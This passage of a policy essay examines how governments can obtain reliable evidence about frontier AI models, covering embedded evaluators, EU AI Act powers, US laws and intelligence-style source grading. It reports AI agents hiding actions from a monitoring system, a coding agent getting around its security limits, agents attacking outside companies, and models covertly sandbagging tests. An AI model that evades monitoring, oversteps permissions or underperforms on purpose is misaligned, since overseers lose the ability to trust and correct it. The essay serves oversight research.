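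METR is funded by donations and says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Developers do give it the model access and free usage it needs for its research. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Those ties are a reason to have more than one evaluator with full publication rights at Anthropic.

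### What the first reports contained

The agreements of October and November are recent, and Transluce's staff were due to start only in early December, so the best public evidence of what embedded evaluators can find comes from a smaller exercise at OpenAI, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices the researchers used never left the building.

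METR and Redwood published a summary of their pilot review on 22 October. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to get around security limits and act with all of its user's permissions. OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

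Testing through a customer account would not have uncovered the first flaw, because customers never see the monitoring system. The flaw is also relevant to the unchecked claim in the GPT-6 Astra system card that OpenAI monitors and contains the model during internal use. METR and Redwood examined the system as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it, so the flaws show that officials had good reason to want an outside check, but not that the monitoring was inadequate by Astra's release in September.

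The public learned much less than OpenAI did. The company received a 61-page report, while the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. METR and Redwood both expected future evaluations to be more transparent, and the terms Apollo and Transluce later accepted do allow more transparency.

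METR published a larger study of Anthropic on 5 November, based on interviews with employees and about 11 weeks of internal data. The project is separate from the embedded programme and began before it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In one comparison, its models gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years to October 2025. METR thought help from AI explained much of the increase, though its researchers disagreed on some points.

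Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that a full explanation of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

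That is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but a weak reason to keep them from a government that can protect secrets. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Investors might welcome news of rapid progress and regulators might worry about it, so it is hard to say whether the company's interests would have favored redacting more or less.

### What governments receive

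Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangerous behaviour early. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. For a government, the biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for the regulator and reports to it, whereas METR and Anthropic both chose their arrangement, and METR will report to the public after Anthropic has made its redactions.

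The terms that the companies and evaluators have described give officials no right to the full findings. OpenAI presents its pilots as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but the accord sends auditors' findings to the company's board. The open letter's conditions cover publication and communication with boards but include no duty to inform a government.

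Officials can still learn a lot from the published reports. An AI safety institute that reads about a flaw in one company's monitoring can ask the other developers whether they have checked for it. It can also give more weight to a claim in a system card if METR has seen the underlying records and agrees. But the institute would get the public version, and the most sensitive evidence is the most likely to be missing from it. If Transluce discovers that an unreleased OpenAI model deceives the people overseeing it, the board's committee will receive the evidence, but the published terms don't require anyone to tell the government.

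## The case for legal powers to compel evidence

METR may soon know more about Anthropic's unreleased models than any government official does, but a government would still have to ask Anthropic for the same information. Supporters of legal powers think a public judgment cannot rest on evidence that a company is free to withhold, because officials cannot tell whether a record that shows no problems is complete.

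Suppose a developer has ten internal reports on a model's hacking ability and gives a government institute nine of them. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer may not have broken any promise. If the law required it to hand over every report, including any that threatened a major launch, the developer might still hide the tenth, but it could be fined for doing so.

### A company's account and a regulator's evidence

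A law that only requires AI developers to publish or report information leaves officials relying on the company's account. Powers to inspect, copy records or question staff address this concern better because they give officials evidence they can use to form their own account.

If an AI agent escapes its test environment, then under a reporting law the company decides whether the event meets the legal definition of an incident and writes the description. An inspector with the power to compel evidence could read the logs for that week and the weeks before, and ask the engineer on duty when the trouble started.

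A company's account can be incomplete even if the company is honest. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had submitted the incident reports that the EU's AI Act requires. She still had no overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), partly because AI companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. An inspector could not recover logs that were never kept, but would find out that they were missing.

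### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It is less clear how far the Act applies to a model that an American developer uses only internally. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It shares this work with national authorities, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* describes.

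*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets European Commission officials demand the technical documents that developers must keep, along with anything else they need to judge whether a developer is complying. The Act sets no standard deadline, so each request has its own. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power "the foundation of the enforcement architecture", because the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information about a model's abilities and training.

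A document that existed before the regulator requested it is usually better evidence than an answer written for the regulator. But the company still searches its own files and decides which documents fit the request.

*Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself. Officials can test a model when they don't have enough information to judge compliance. They can also test one of the most capable models to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers, without having to show that an earlier request failed. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such a test by issuing a formal alert.

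The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details and, on paper, gives testers very broad access. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, along with everything the developer's own employees can access, and more. The Commission sets the time limit and can specify how fast the model must respond, so a developer could not comply by providing a connection too slow for serious testing.

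The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the tests. Otherwise the developer could read the testers' questions and work out which dangers they were looking for.

The Commission picks the outside experts, and a developer can object only if it thinks an expert does not meet the Act's criteria. Transluce's team, by contrast, needs OpenAI's approval. Once the Commission opens formal proceedings, it can make a company justify each confidentiality claim and can overrule the claim.

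Mondaq's legal guide *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, a developer can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that percentage is €600 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it finds a likely breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage.

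**Inspection.** A recent amendment, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, lets AI Office inspectors enter a developer's business premises, copy records, ask employees for explanations and record their answers, and seal rooms during the inspection. Articles 91 and 92 do not allow officials to enter a developer's offices or question its staff. If anyone obstructs the inspectors, national authorities must help and can call the police. The AI Office can also order a company to keep documents it might otherwise delete.

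But these powers apply to AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and not to the models underneath them. They cover products whose maker also built the model, which probably includes ChatGPT. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists further exceptions, including systems for law enforcement and border management.

The premises must also be in the EU, but OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. An inspector investigating a complaint about ChatGPT could also learn something useful about the model by visiting a European office, but would find much less evidence there of how OpenAI had tested an unreleased model.

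### The first binding requests

The Commission used Article 91 for the first time in late August 2026, after the summer's attacks by AI agents on outside companies. It sent requests to more than thirty companies but did not name them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Some requests concerned copyright and summaries of training data. The others were about safety, including how developers monitored models after release and whether they had outside experts test them.

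Virkkunen described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act. The detailed terms are in the voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators. They can skip this if the model is similar in safety to one they have already assessed, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and find none. The developer is the first to decide whether an exception applies, so the Commission was sensible to ask how developers had handled this.

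The companies answered, and by early November the AI Office was still analysing what they had sent. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and how many incidents had happened in Europe. The Commission was still asking for these basic facts almost four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

That is partly because the powers were new. It also shows how slowly a regulator learns when each answer only helps it decide what to ask next. Virkkunen said that information requests always came first and that formal investigations could follow.

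The Commission may not yet be ready to use its testing power fully, because a right to a model's weights is of little use until officials have somewhere safe to keep them. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, says that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' statements alone.

### State laws in America

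California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a reporting law. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation. The law also protects whistleblowers.

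New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, officials mostly read what the company itself has written. They could learn more by going to court, where a judge can order a company to produce documents. California has already sued OpenAI.

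Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. An auditor can look at records that would never appear in a company's own report, but the state still depends on what the auditor reports. Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with the auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Even if both worked as intended, they would improve private checks but would not send state inspectors into companies.

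### The FTC and the FRONTIER Act

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may have the strongest power to gather evidence from American AI companies, although it was set up to police unfair competition and deception of consumers, not to deal with AI. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which compel a company to produce documents, answer written questions and give testimony under oath. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a court to enforce the demand.

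This power is broad, but the FTC can use it only for the agency's own purposes. The FTC could reasonably ask whether a developer misled customers about a product's safety. It would have a harder time justifying a general study of whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress sponsored mainly by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would create powers designed for that job. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced and sent to two House committees on 23 July 2026, with no further action by early September. In September OpenAI backed the bill's mandatory audits but did not endorse the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

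The strictest rules in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) apply to developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier could see unredacted records, use the company's systems and talk to its staff. It would have to report at least every six months and describe any material limit on its access.

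The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. Officials could ask for the unredacted report and the material behind it, and could order an extra assessment after an incident, neither of which OpenAI's November agreements provide for. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development or use.

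Smaller developers that still meet the bill's "large" threshold would need an annual audit by an outside firm. The bill is unclear about whether officials would see the full audit report. One provision gives them a redacted copy, while another requires the developer to send them an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication. The developer could also stop auditors from taking notes or copying documents, which would protect trade secrets but make it harder for auditors to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

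The fines for obstructing a verifier are modest for companies of this size. At $1 million a day, a month's refusal would cost about $30 million per violation, which might be cheaper than delaying an important launch. The attorney general could also seek a court order, which would probably worry the company more. Disobeying an emergency suspension could cost up to $10 million a day.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk, though state attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the bill targets.

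| Law | What officials receive | How soon | Whose account it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | 15 days after an incident; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The company's |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Safety framework and incident reports | 72 hours after an incident | The company's |
| AI Act, Article 91 (EU) | Documents and answers to the Commission's questions | Deadline in each request | The company's, on questions the regulator chooses |
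| SB 315 (Illinois) | Audits | Yearly from 2028 | An auditor's |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Verifier's report, with supporting material on request | At least every six months | A licensed verifier's |
| AI Act, Article 92 (EU) | Access to the model, including its weights | Deadline in each decision | The regulator's own tests |
| AI Act, Article 75a (EU) | Copied records and staff interviews, for AI systems only | During an inspection | The regulator's own inspection |
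| FTC civil investigative demand (federal) | Documents, written answers and sworn testimony | Date in each demand | The company's documents and witnesses, under legal compulsion |

### What compulsion could cost

Opponents of compulsion worry that it would produce worse answers. An engineer who talks to AISI every week might mention, without being asked, that a model did something odd. If AISI could fine the company, a lawyer might join the call and the engineer might answer only what was asked.

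There are already signs in Europe that legal powers to compel evidence could make companies more guarded. Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows lawyers to supply the information regulators request, and a guide on Mondaq advises companies to review their answers carefully before sending them. Some of this checking will make the answers more accurate. But a company that can be fined for a misleading sentence also has good reason to leave out anything speculative, including an employee's early suspicion that something is wrong.

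A tester on friendly terms with a developer can also get access that a regulator lacks. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May 2026 AISI, which has no statutory powers, had tested Anthropic's Mythos model. The Commission still had no access to Mythos after four or five meetings with Anthropic, although OpenAI had offered it a different model. This suggests that a developer may be more comfortable with a tester that cannot punish it, but it doesn't show that compulsion fails, because the Commission could not yet enforce its powers.

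Finding independent experts is another problem. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the past year. This precaution is reasonable, but the people who know most about testing these models have often learned it by working with the companies. The FRONTIER Act seems to allow for a shortage too. Developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one with room for them, and a federal watchdog would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers.

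These are better reasons to write the laws carefully than to do without them. A government does not have to use its strongest power first. The AI Act lets officials hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before they demand information or access. A country could also keep its testers and its enforcers in separate offices, so that engineers could speak more freely to the testers. It would then have to decide what the testers must pass on to the enforcers. The separation would achieve little if the testers had to pass on everything, but the enforcers would learn nothing from the testing if the testers passed on nothing.

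### How bank supervisors combine the two

Anthropic's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank examiners is useful because examiners have both formal powers and a close working relationship with the banks they oversee. In the United States, federal examiners can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They rarely need to go that far. At the largest banks, examiners work with the same managers for long periods and get most of their information through ordinary meetings and requests.

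Banks still talk to their supervisors, even though the supervisors can punish them. One reason may be that refusing would only lead to a formal demand. The law also reduces the risk of being frank, because a bank can show its supervisor a legally privileged document without losing the right to withhold it from people who sue the bank. With the same protection, an AI developer might be more willing to share its lawyers' advice or an embarrassing internal review.

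The comparison has limits. Bank examiners have had generations to learn the signs of a failing bank, and they can compare hundreds of banks that keep similar accounts. AI regulators have only a few companies to compare, each with its own tests and thresholds, and the technology may change while they are still training inspectors.

Even experienced supervisors with full access and legal powers can fail. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory findings still open, about three times as many as similar banks had. In its own review, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they found. They had much of the evidence but were too slow to act on it.

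## How much weight an interested source deserves

If a developer reports that it tried to get its new model to help with a biological weapon and failed, supporters of voluntary partnership would discount the report slightly because the company wants to sell the model, while sceptics would discount it heavily. How much to discount it depends less on the company's motives than on how often the company would give the same reassurance about a dangerous model. Even an honest company may give false reassurance if its test is poor, and a company with every reason to mislead may still report accurately.

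Intelligence agencies have rules for weighing sources like this, and most of the rules would work for AI developers with little change.

### Grading the source and the claim separately

British naval intelligence devised the Admiralty system during the Second World War, and NATO adopted a version of it. An officer gives each report a letter for the source's record and a number for how likely the claim is to be true. The table simplifies NATO's 2003 definitions, which Dragos posted on a working group's online forum.

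| Letter | The source | Number | The claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by a separate source |
| B | Usually reliable: right in the past, some doubt in a given case | 2 | Probably true, though the sources may not be independent |
| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, but fits what is known |
| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than right | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with what is known |
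| E | Unreliable: has proved unworthy of any confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier information |
| F | Cannot be judged: never used before | 6 | Cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

The officer has to choose the letter, which rates the source's reliability, independently of the number, which rates the information's credibility. A usually reliable source whose latest claim fits no known pattern gets B6. Curveball would have started at F, because nobody had used him before. The Defense Intelligence Agency treated credible information as proof of a valid source, so in effect it based the letter on the number.

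Claims in the same system card can get different ratings. OpenAI's virology score for GPT-6 Astra came within two points of SecureBio's, so that claim could get a 1 if SecureBio's check was independent. OpenAI reported no outside check on its claim that it contains the model during internal use, so that claim would get a 3 at best.

The letter is harder to choose because it depends on the source's past reliability, which officials can know only if somebody checked its earlier claims. For much of what a company says about its unreleased models, the right letter is F. An F means that the company's record cannot support the claim, not that the company is untrustworthy.

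The letter grade also leaves out motive. A company could earn a B by reporting accurately on ten minor releases, then face a launch worth billions of dollars that a bad result would delay for months. Its record would be a poor guide to whether its statements about that launch are accurate.

People find it hard to keep the two grades separate. Officers mostly assign matching pairs, such as A1 or C3, and they reportedly give B2 more than any other grade. In 1975 Samet had US Army captains interpret the grades in two different tasks, and a third of the time their answers were ambiguous or inconsistent. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) studied how 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts rated information with different combinations of grades. Earlier experiments had found that analysts judged the same information less consistently when one grade was favorable and the other unfavorable.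 Officials would face that problem if, for example, a company with a poor record made a claim that other evidence supported.

### Stating confidence and describing sources

After the September 11 attacks and the failed estimate on Iraq, Congress told American intelligence agencies to express uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, introduced standards in 2007, and its *IC Analytic Standards* lists revisions in 2015 and 2023.

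The main directive is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203. It gives analysts seven phrases for probability, each with its own range. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent, "unlikely" 20 to 45 and "likely" 55 to 80. Analysts also explain their confidence in the basis for a judgment, which depends partly on the number and quality of their sources. They must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

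An official might write that a model is very unlikely to be able to attack a power grid, then add in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgment is low because the developer ran the only test. This is clearer than the 2002 US intelligence estimate's statement that Iraq "has" biological weapons.

The 2007 version of ICD 203 did not define confidence levels, and agencies have used them inconsistently. Likelihood and confidence also overlap, because an analyst who puts the chance of something at 99 per cent can hardly have low confidence in that judgment.

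ODNI also wants analysts to say when an argument depends on an assumption and what would follow if the assumption were wrong. An official who relied on the reassuring scores in the GPT-6 Astra card would have to state the assumption that the model did not deliberately underperform on the tests.

A companion directive, ICD 206, covers the sources themselves. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, as the directive is titled, defines a source descriptor as a brief account of whatever affects one source's quality. This can include the source's access, motives, possible bias, expertise and validation, and the age of the information. A source summary statement describes the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together, which ones matter most to the main judgments, and which ones meaningfully support or contradict one another. In the 2002 estimate, an accurate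 summary statement would have shown that nearly all the reporting on mobile factories came from one man.

ODNI strongly encourages source summary statements but does not require them, and agencies remove the sourcing from anything they release to the public to protect spies and foreign partners. A government has much less reason to hide that a claim about an OpenAI model came from OpenAI, so it could publish most of its source summary statement.

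### What a reassuring report is worth

A worked example shows how much a developer's stake can matter. The numbers are invented, but the method works with any others.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. The developer tests it and reports "not found". If the ability is absent, the developer would report this 95 per cent of the time. If it is present, the developer would miss it and report the same thing 40 per cent of the time.

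Of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the ability, and the developer would report "not found" for 120 of those. The other 700 would lack it, and the developer would report "not found" for 665. That makes 785 "not found" reports, of which 120 are wrong. After such a report, the official's estimate of the chance that the ability is present should therefore fall from 30 per cent to about 15.

If the developer puts less effort into elicitation, it may miss the ability 60 per cent of the time. It would then issue 180 wrong reports out of 845, and the estimate would fall only to about 21 per cent. The report would lose about two-fifths of its value. Under ICD 203, the official could no longer call the ability "very unlikely" and would have to keep "unlikely", the term that applied before the test.

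The likelihood ratio expresses the same change in one number. With good elicitation, a report of "not found" is about 2.4 times as probable if the ability is absent as if it is present (95 divided by 40). With weak elicitation, the ratio is about 1.6. At a ratio of 1, the company is equally likely to report "not found" whether or not the ability is present, so the official should ignore the report.

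A given miss rate justifies the same discount whether the company rushed the test, chose an easy one or dropped a bad result. Officials therefore don't have to prove bad faith before discounting the company's results. They do have to estimate the miss rate, and one page of results rarely contains enough information for that.

Even an honest report that a test did not find an ability may not be reassuring enough. If an official initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the model has the ability, the test would have to miss it less than about 12 per cent of the time to bring that estimate below 5 per cent.

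Weak elicitation reduces the value of bad news as evidence much less than it reduces the value of good news. A report that the developer found the ability would raise the estimate from 30 to about 84 per cent with the original figures, and to about 77 per cent with weak elicitation.

### When silence is evidence

Officials also have to decide what to infer when a company has not published results. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that withholding information can be a sign of bad news.

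In a hypothetical case, four developers have each tested a model and know its danger score. The scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, with 4 the most dangerous. The developers can keep their scores secret but cannot lie about them. If all four stay silent, officials will assume that each model has the average score, 2.5. The developer with a 1 therefore gains by publishing. Officials now know that the other three average 3, so the developer with a 2 publishes as well. That raises the average of the remaining two to 3.5, so the developer with a 3 also publishes. Officials can then infer that the last silent developer has the 4.

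If AI companies were in this position, governments would have little need to compel disclosure. But the argument depends on officials knowing that every developer has a test result. In 1985 Ronald Dye, who studied company accounts, showed that it fails when a company might have nothing to disclose. A developer with a bad result can then stay silent and be mistaken for one that never ran the test.

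Suppose 30 out of 100 models would do badly on a test. Developers test 70 per cent of the models, publish every good result and hide every bad one. They publish 49 good results and say nothing about the other 51 models. Of those 51, 21 did badly on the test. Nobody tested the rest, of which 9 would have done badly and 21 would have done well. So 30 of the 51, or about 59 per cent, did badly or would have done.

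| Chance that the developer ran the test | Chance of a bad result, given silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 100% | 100% |

Much of the effect comes when an official goes from nearly sure to certain that the company ran the test. An official who is 90 per cent sure still has to allow for roughly a one-in-five chance that the result was good, or would have been if the company had run the test. Proof that the company ran it would remove that doubt.

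A register of tests could show whether developers had disclosed all their results. Developers would enter each test before running it, along with the model version, the planned effort and the score that would cause concern. If they later published no result, officials could infer that it was bad. Medical researchers register clinical trials for much the same reason.

Registers can discourage testing, though, because a developer that expected a bad result could avoid suspicion by not running the test. Officials would then be back at 30 per cent. Governments would therefore need to specify a minimum set of tests or treat a missing test as a reason for concern. A developer could also try a test informally and register it only if the model did well. To detect this, an inspector or embedded evaluator would have to compare the register with the company's computing records.

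Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that disclosure has no downside, but disclosing attack methods can help attackers. A confidential register would let officials see that a test took place without telling attackers how to repeat it.

### Bias in more than one direction

In the examples so far, the developer wants its model to look harmless, but a company with a product to sell may also exaggerate what the product can do, as Curveball exaggerated Iraq's weapons.

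Exaggeration weakens alarming reports more than reassuring ones. In the worked example, the developer wrongly reports the ability in 5 per cent of the models that lack it, so a report of "found" raises the estimate to 84 per cent. If a company eager to impress investors did this for 20 per cent of those models, the same report would raise the estimate to only about 56 per cent.

An admission that hurts the company deserves more weight, because a company would seldom make one falsely. If a company without a problem would admit to one only 1 per cent of the time, the estimated probability that the problem exists would rise to about 96 per cent.

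It can be hard to tell whether a disclosure hurts the company that makes it. OpenAI's doubts about catching covert sandbagging are a clear admission against interest, because they gave customers no new reason to buy the model. The Critical rating for hacking is a less clear case, because it was also good publicity. A company might also make small admissions to gain trust for one large reassurance, so officials should give extra weight only to the admission, not to the whole document.

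### What too large a discount can cost

Interested sources are sometimes right. On 10 May 1950, South Korea's defence ministry warned at a press conference that North Korean troops were massing at the border. South Korea had an obvious interest in getting American help, since the United States had left the country's forces with only light weapons and little training. North Korea invaded on 25 June and took Washington by surprise.

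That autumn, as American and allied forces pushed the North Koreans back, China warned through diplomats that it would enter the war if foreign troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line between North and South Korea. China would have had good reason to make this threat even if it were bluffing. On 12 October the CIA judged that full-scale Chinese intervention was "not probable in 1950". Three Chinese field armies entered Korea on 13 and 14 October.

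*Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001) attributes these failures to a belief among officials in Washington that Moscow controlled every communist government and did not want a world war. The officials also explained away plenty of evidence from other sources, including intercepted messages about Chinese troop movements. Rose's explanation is less convenient for developers than one that blamed too much suspicion of interested sources.

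Korea is therefore weak evidence against discounting for motive, but it shows how much damage a fixed starting belief can do. In the worked example, an official who began at 2 per cent instead of 30 would reach only about 20 per cent after the developer reported finding the ability. The official might still dismiss the danger, even though the report came from the company with the most to lose by making it.

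### A source statement for one verdict

An official could write the following about OpenAI's judgment that GPT-6 Astra is below the "High" level for self-improvement. No agency wrote this example.

An illustrative source statement might read: "This assessment depends on one source, the system card OpenAI published on 3 September 2026. OpenAI built the model, chose and ran all five tests, and set the threshold. It has better access to the evidence than anyone else, but it also had a reason to prefer a lower rating, because a High rating could have led to stricter controls. In the main test, the model found 32 of 41 bugs. The text of the card omits the score that would count as High, and OpenAI reports no outside check of its rating. The assessment assumes the model was trying, but OpenAI doubts that it could reliably detect covert underperformance. The Admiralty grade is F3. The model is likely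 to be below OpenAI's threshold. Confidence in this judgment is low. Officials would revise it if they obtained the threshold and full test records, or if outside specialists repeated the main test and got a different result."

Officials would need to know how OpenAI's earlier verdicts on self-improvement had held up before they could replace the F with a better-informed rating, which might be a good one. OpenAI might object that it has published many system cards, but publishing many cards doesn't show that they were accurate.

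### The record that would settle the size of the discount

The two sides could settle much of this dispute by measuring how often developers fail to spot a dangerous ability in models that have it. Independent testers would retest models that developers had described as lacking the ability, with full access and enough time for strong elicitation. The worked example assumed that this miss rate was 40 or 60 per cent.

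Testers would need many cases to measure how often a company's reassurances miss a dangerous ability. By the usual statistical standards, they would need about 50 models that really had the ability to tell a miss rate of 40 per cent from one of 60. If only three models in ten had it, the testers would have to check more than 150 reassurances. They could reach that number faster by combining results from several companies and several kinds of danger, but would then learn less about any one company.

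The testers should also choose the claims at random, because a sample of suspicious ones would make developers look worse than they are. Developers would have to keep old model versions and test records. Agreement on a single score, such as the virology result for Astra, supports discounting that kind of claim only slightly, but it gives no information about tests that the company dropped.

Testers with no commercial stake also make mistakes. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its Zero Energy network, but two did. A fair study would therefore compare developers with independent testers who had the same access and time. Suppose developers missed a dangerous ability 60 per cent of the time and independent testers missed it 55 per cent of the time. Only five percentage points of the developers' miss rate would be due to their stake in the result, and governments would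 gain more from better tests than from more independent testers. If independent testers missed it only 20 per cent of the time, the sceptics would be right to give developers' findings much less weight.

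## Whether several reports come from several sources

An official can discount every report about a model correctly and still end up too confident by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose OpenAI, METR and Britain's AISI all conclude that a model cannot do AI research unaided, but METR and AISI both relied on OpenAI's test scores. The official then has only one source for the claim. Intelligence officers use the term "circular reporting" for cases where a single claim arrives by several routes and readers mistake the copies for confirmation.

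### The forged papers from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about uranium from Niger. Journalists later identified the service as Italy's SISMI. One report offered the "verbatim text" of an agreement to sell Iraq 500 tons. It fitted reports the CIA already had from 1999, which showed Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican arranging a visit to Niger.

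In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome papers that included the supposed agreement. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon warned other agencies that it doubted they were genuine. CIA officers had also seen the papers but kept no copies, and the agency's weapons analysts did not obtain any for several months. In January 2003 those analysts were still citing Iraq's attempts to buy African uranium as evidence of a revived nuclear programme, without mentioning the doubts.

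The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, recognised the papers as forgeries as soon as it examined them. They had forged signatures and misspelled words, and one mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then agreed, concluded that the three earlier reports came from the same papers, and withdrew those reports in April 2003. The journalist's papers were the source of the Italian reports, so they could not independently confirm them, though they could have appeared to. The Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction called the failure to examine the papers sooner a major failure of the intelligence system.

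Some of the evidence about Niger did have a separate origin. In February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to ask questions there. A former prime minister told him that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in 1999, which the prime minister took to mean uranium. He let the matter drop and knew of no sale. His account supports the claim that Iraq was interested in uranium but counts against the claim that it bought any. An official who grouped all the Niger reports together could easily have counted it as evidence for both claims.

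### Britain's separate evidence

Lord Butler's committee defended the British government's version of the claim, which was only that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The committee concluded that Britain had intelligence from several sources about the purpose of the 1999 visit to Niger, and separate intelligence about an approach to the Democratic Republic of Congo. It found the Niger intelligence credible partly because uranium made up almost three-quarters of the country's exports. It also argued that the forgery did not undermine the British assessment, because Britain did not have the forged papers when it made that assessment.

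The CIA's experience weakens that last argument, because it did not have the papers either when it received three reports drawn from them. A service can be misled by a forgery it has never seen if it relies on someone else's summary, so the committee's readers would need to know where each British source got its information. The Independent's *Butler 'wrong' on Iraq uranium link* pointed out that the government had never disclosed the separate intelligence. American investigators also thought the story implausible because Iraq already had 550 tons of partly processed uranium, but inspectors were monitoring Iraq's stocks, so they would have been hard to use in a secret programme.

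The committee saw the intelligence and may have been right. The CIA, working from its own files, decided in June 2003 that it no longer had enough other reporting to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. The IAEA could not prove that Iraq had never tried. An outsider can't settle the disagreement by counting sources, because the origins of the British sources are still secret.

### The witnesses who backed up Curveball

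The three people whose reports seemed to support Curveball were a different problem. Nobody has shown that they copied him or one another.

One source was another asylum seeker, who reported in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities for making germ weapons. In October 2003 he flatly contradicted this. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) never explained why he had changed his story, and it still had not withdrawn his original report when the Commission reported in 2005.

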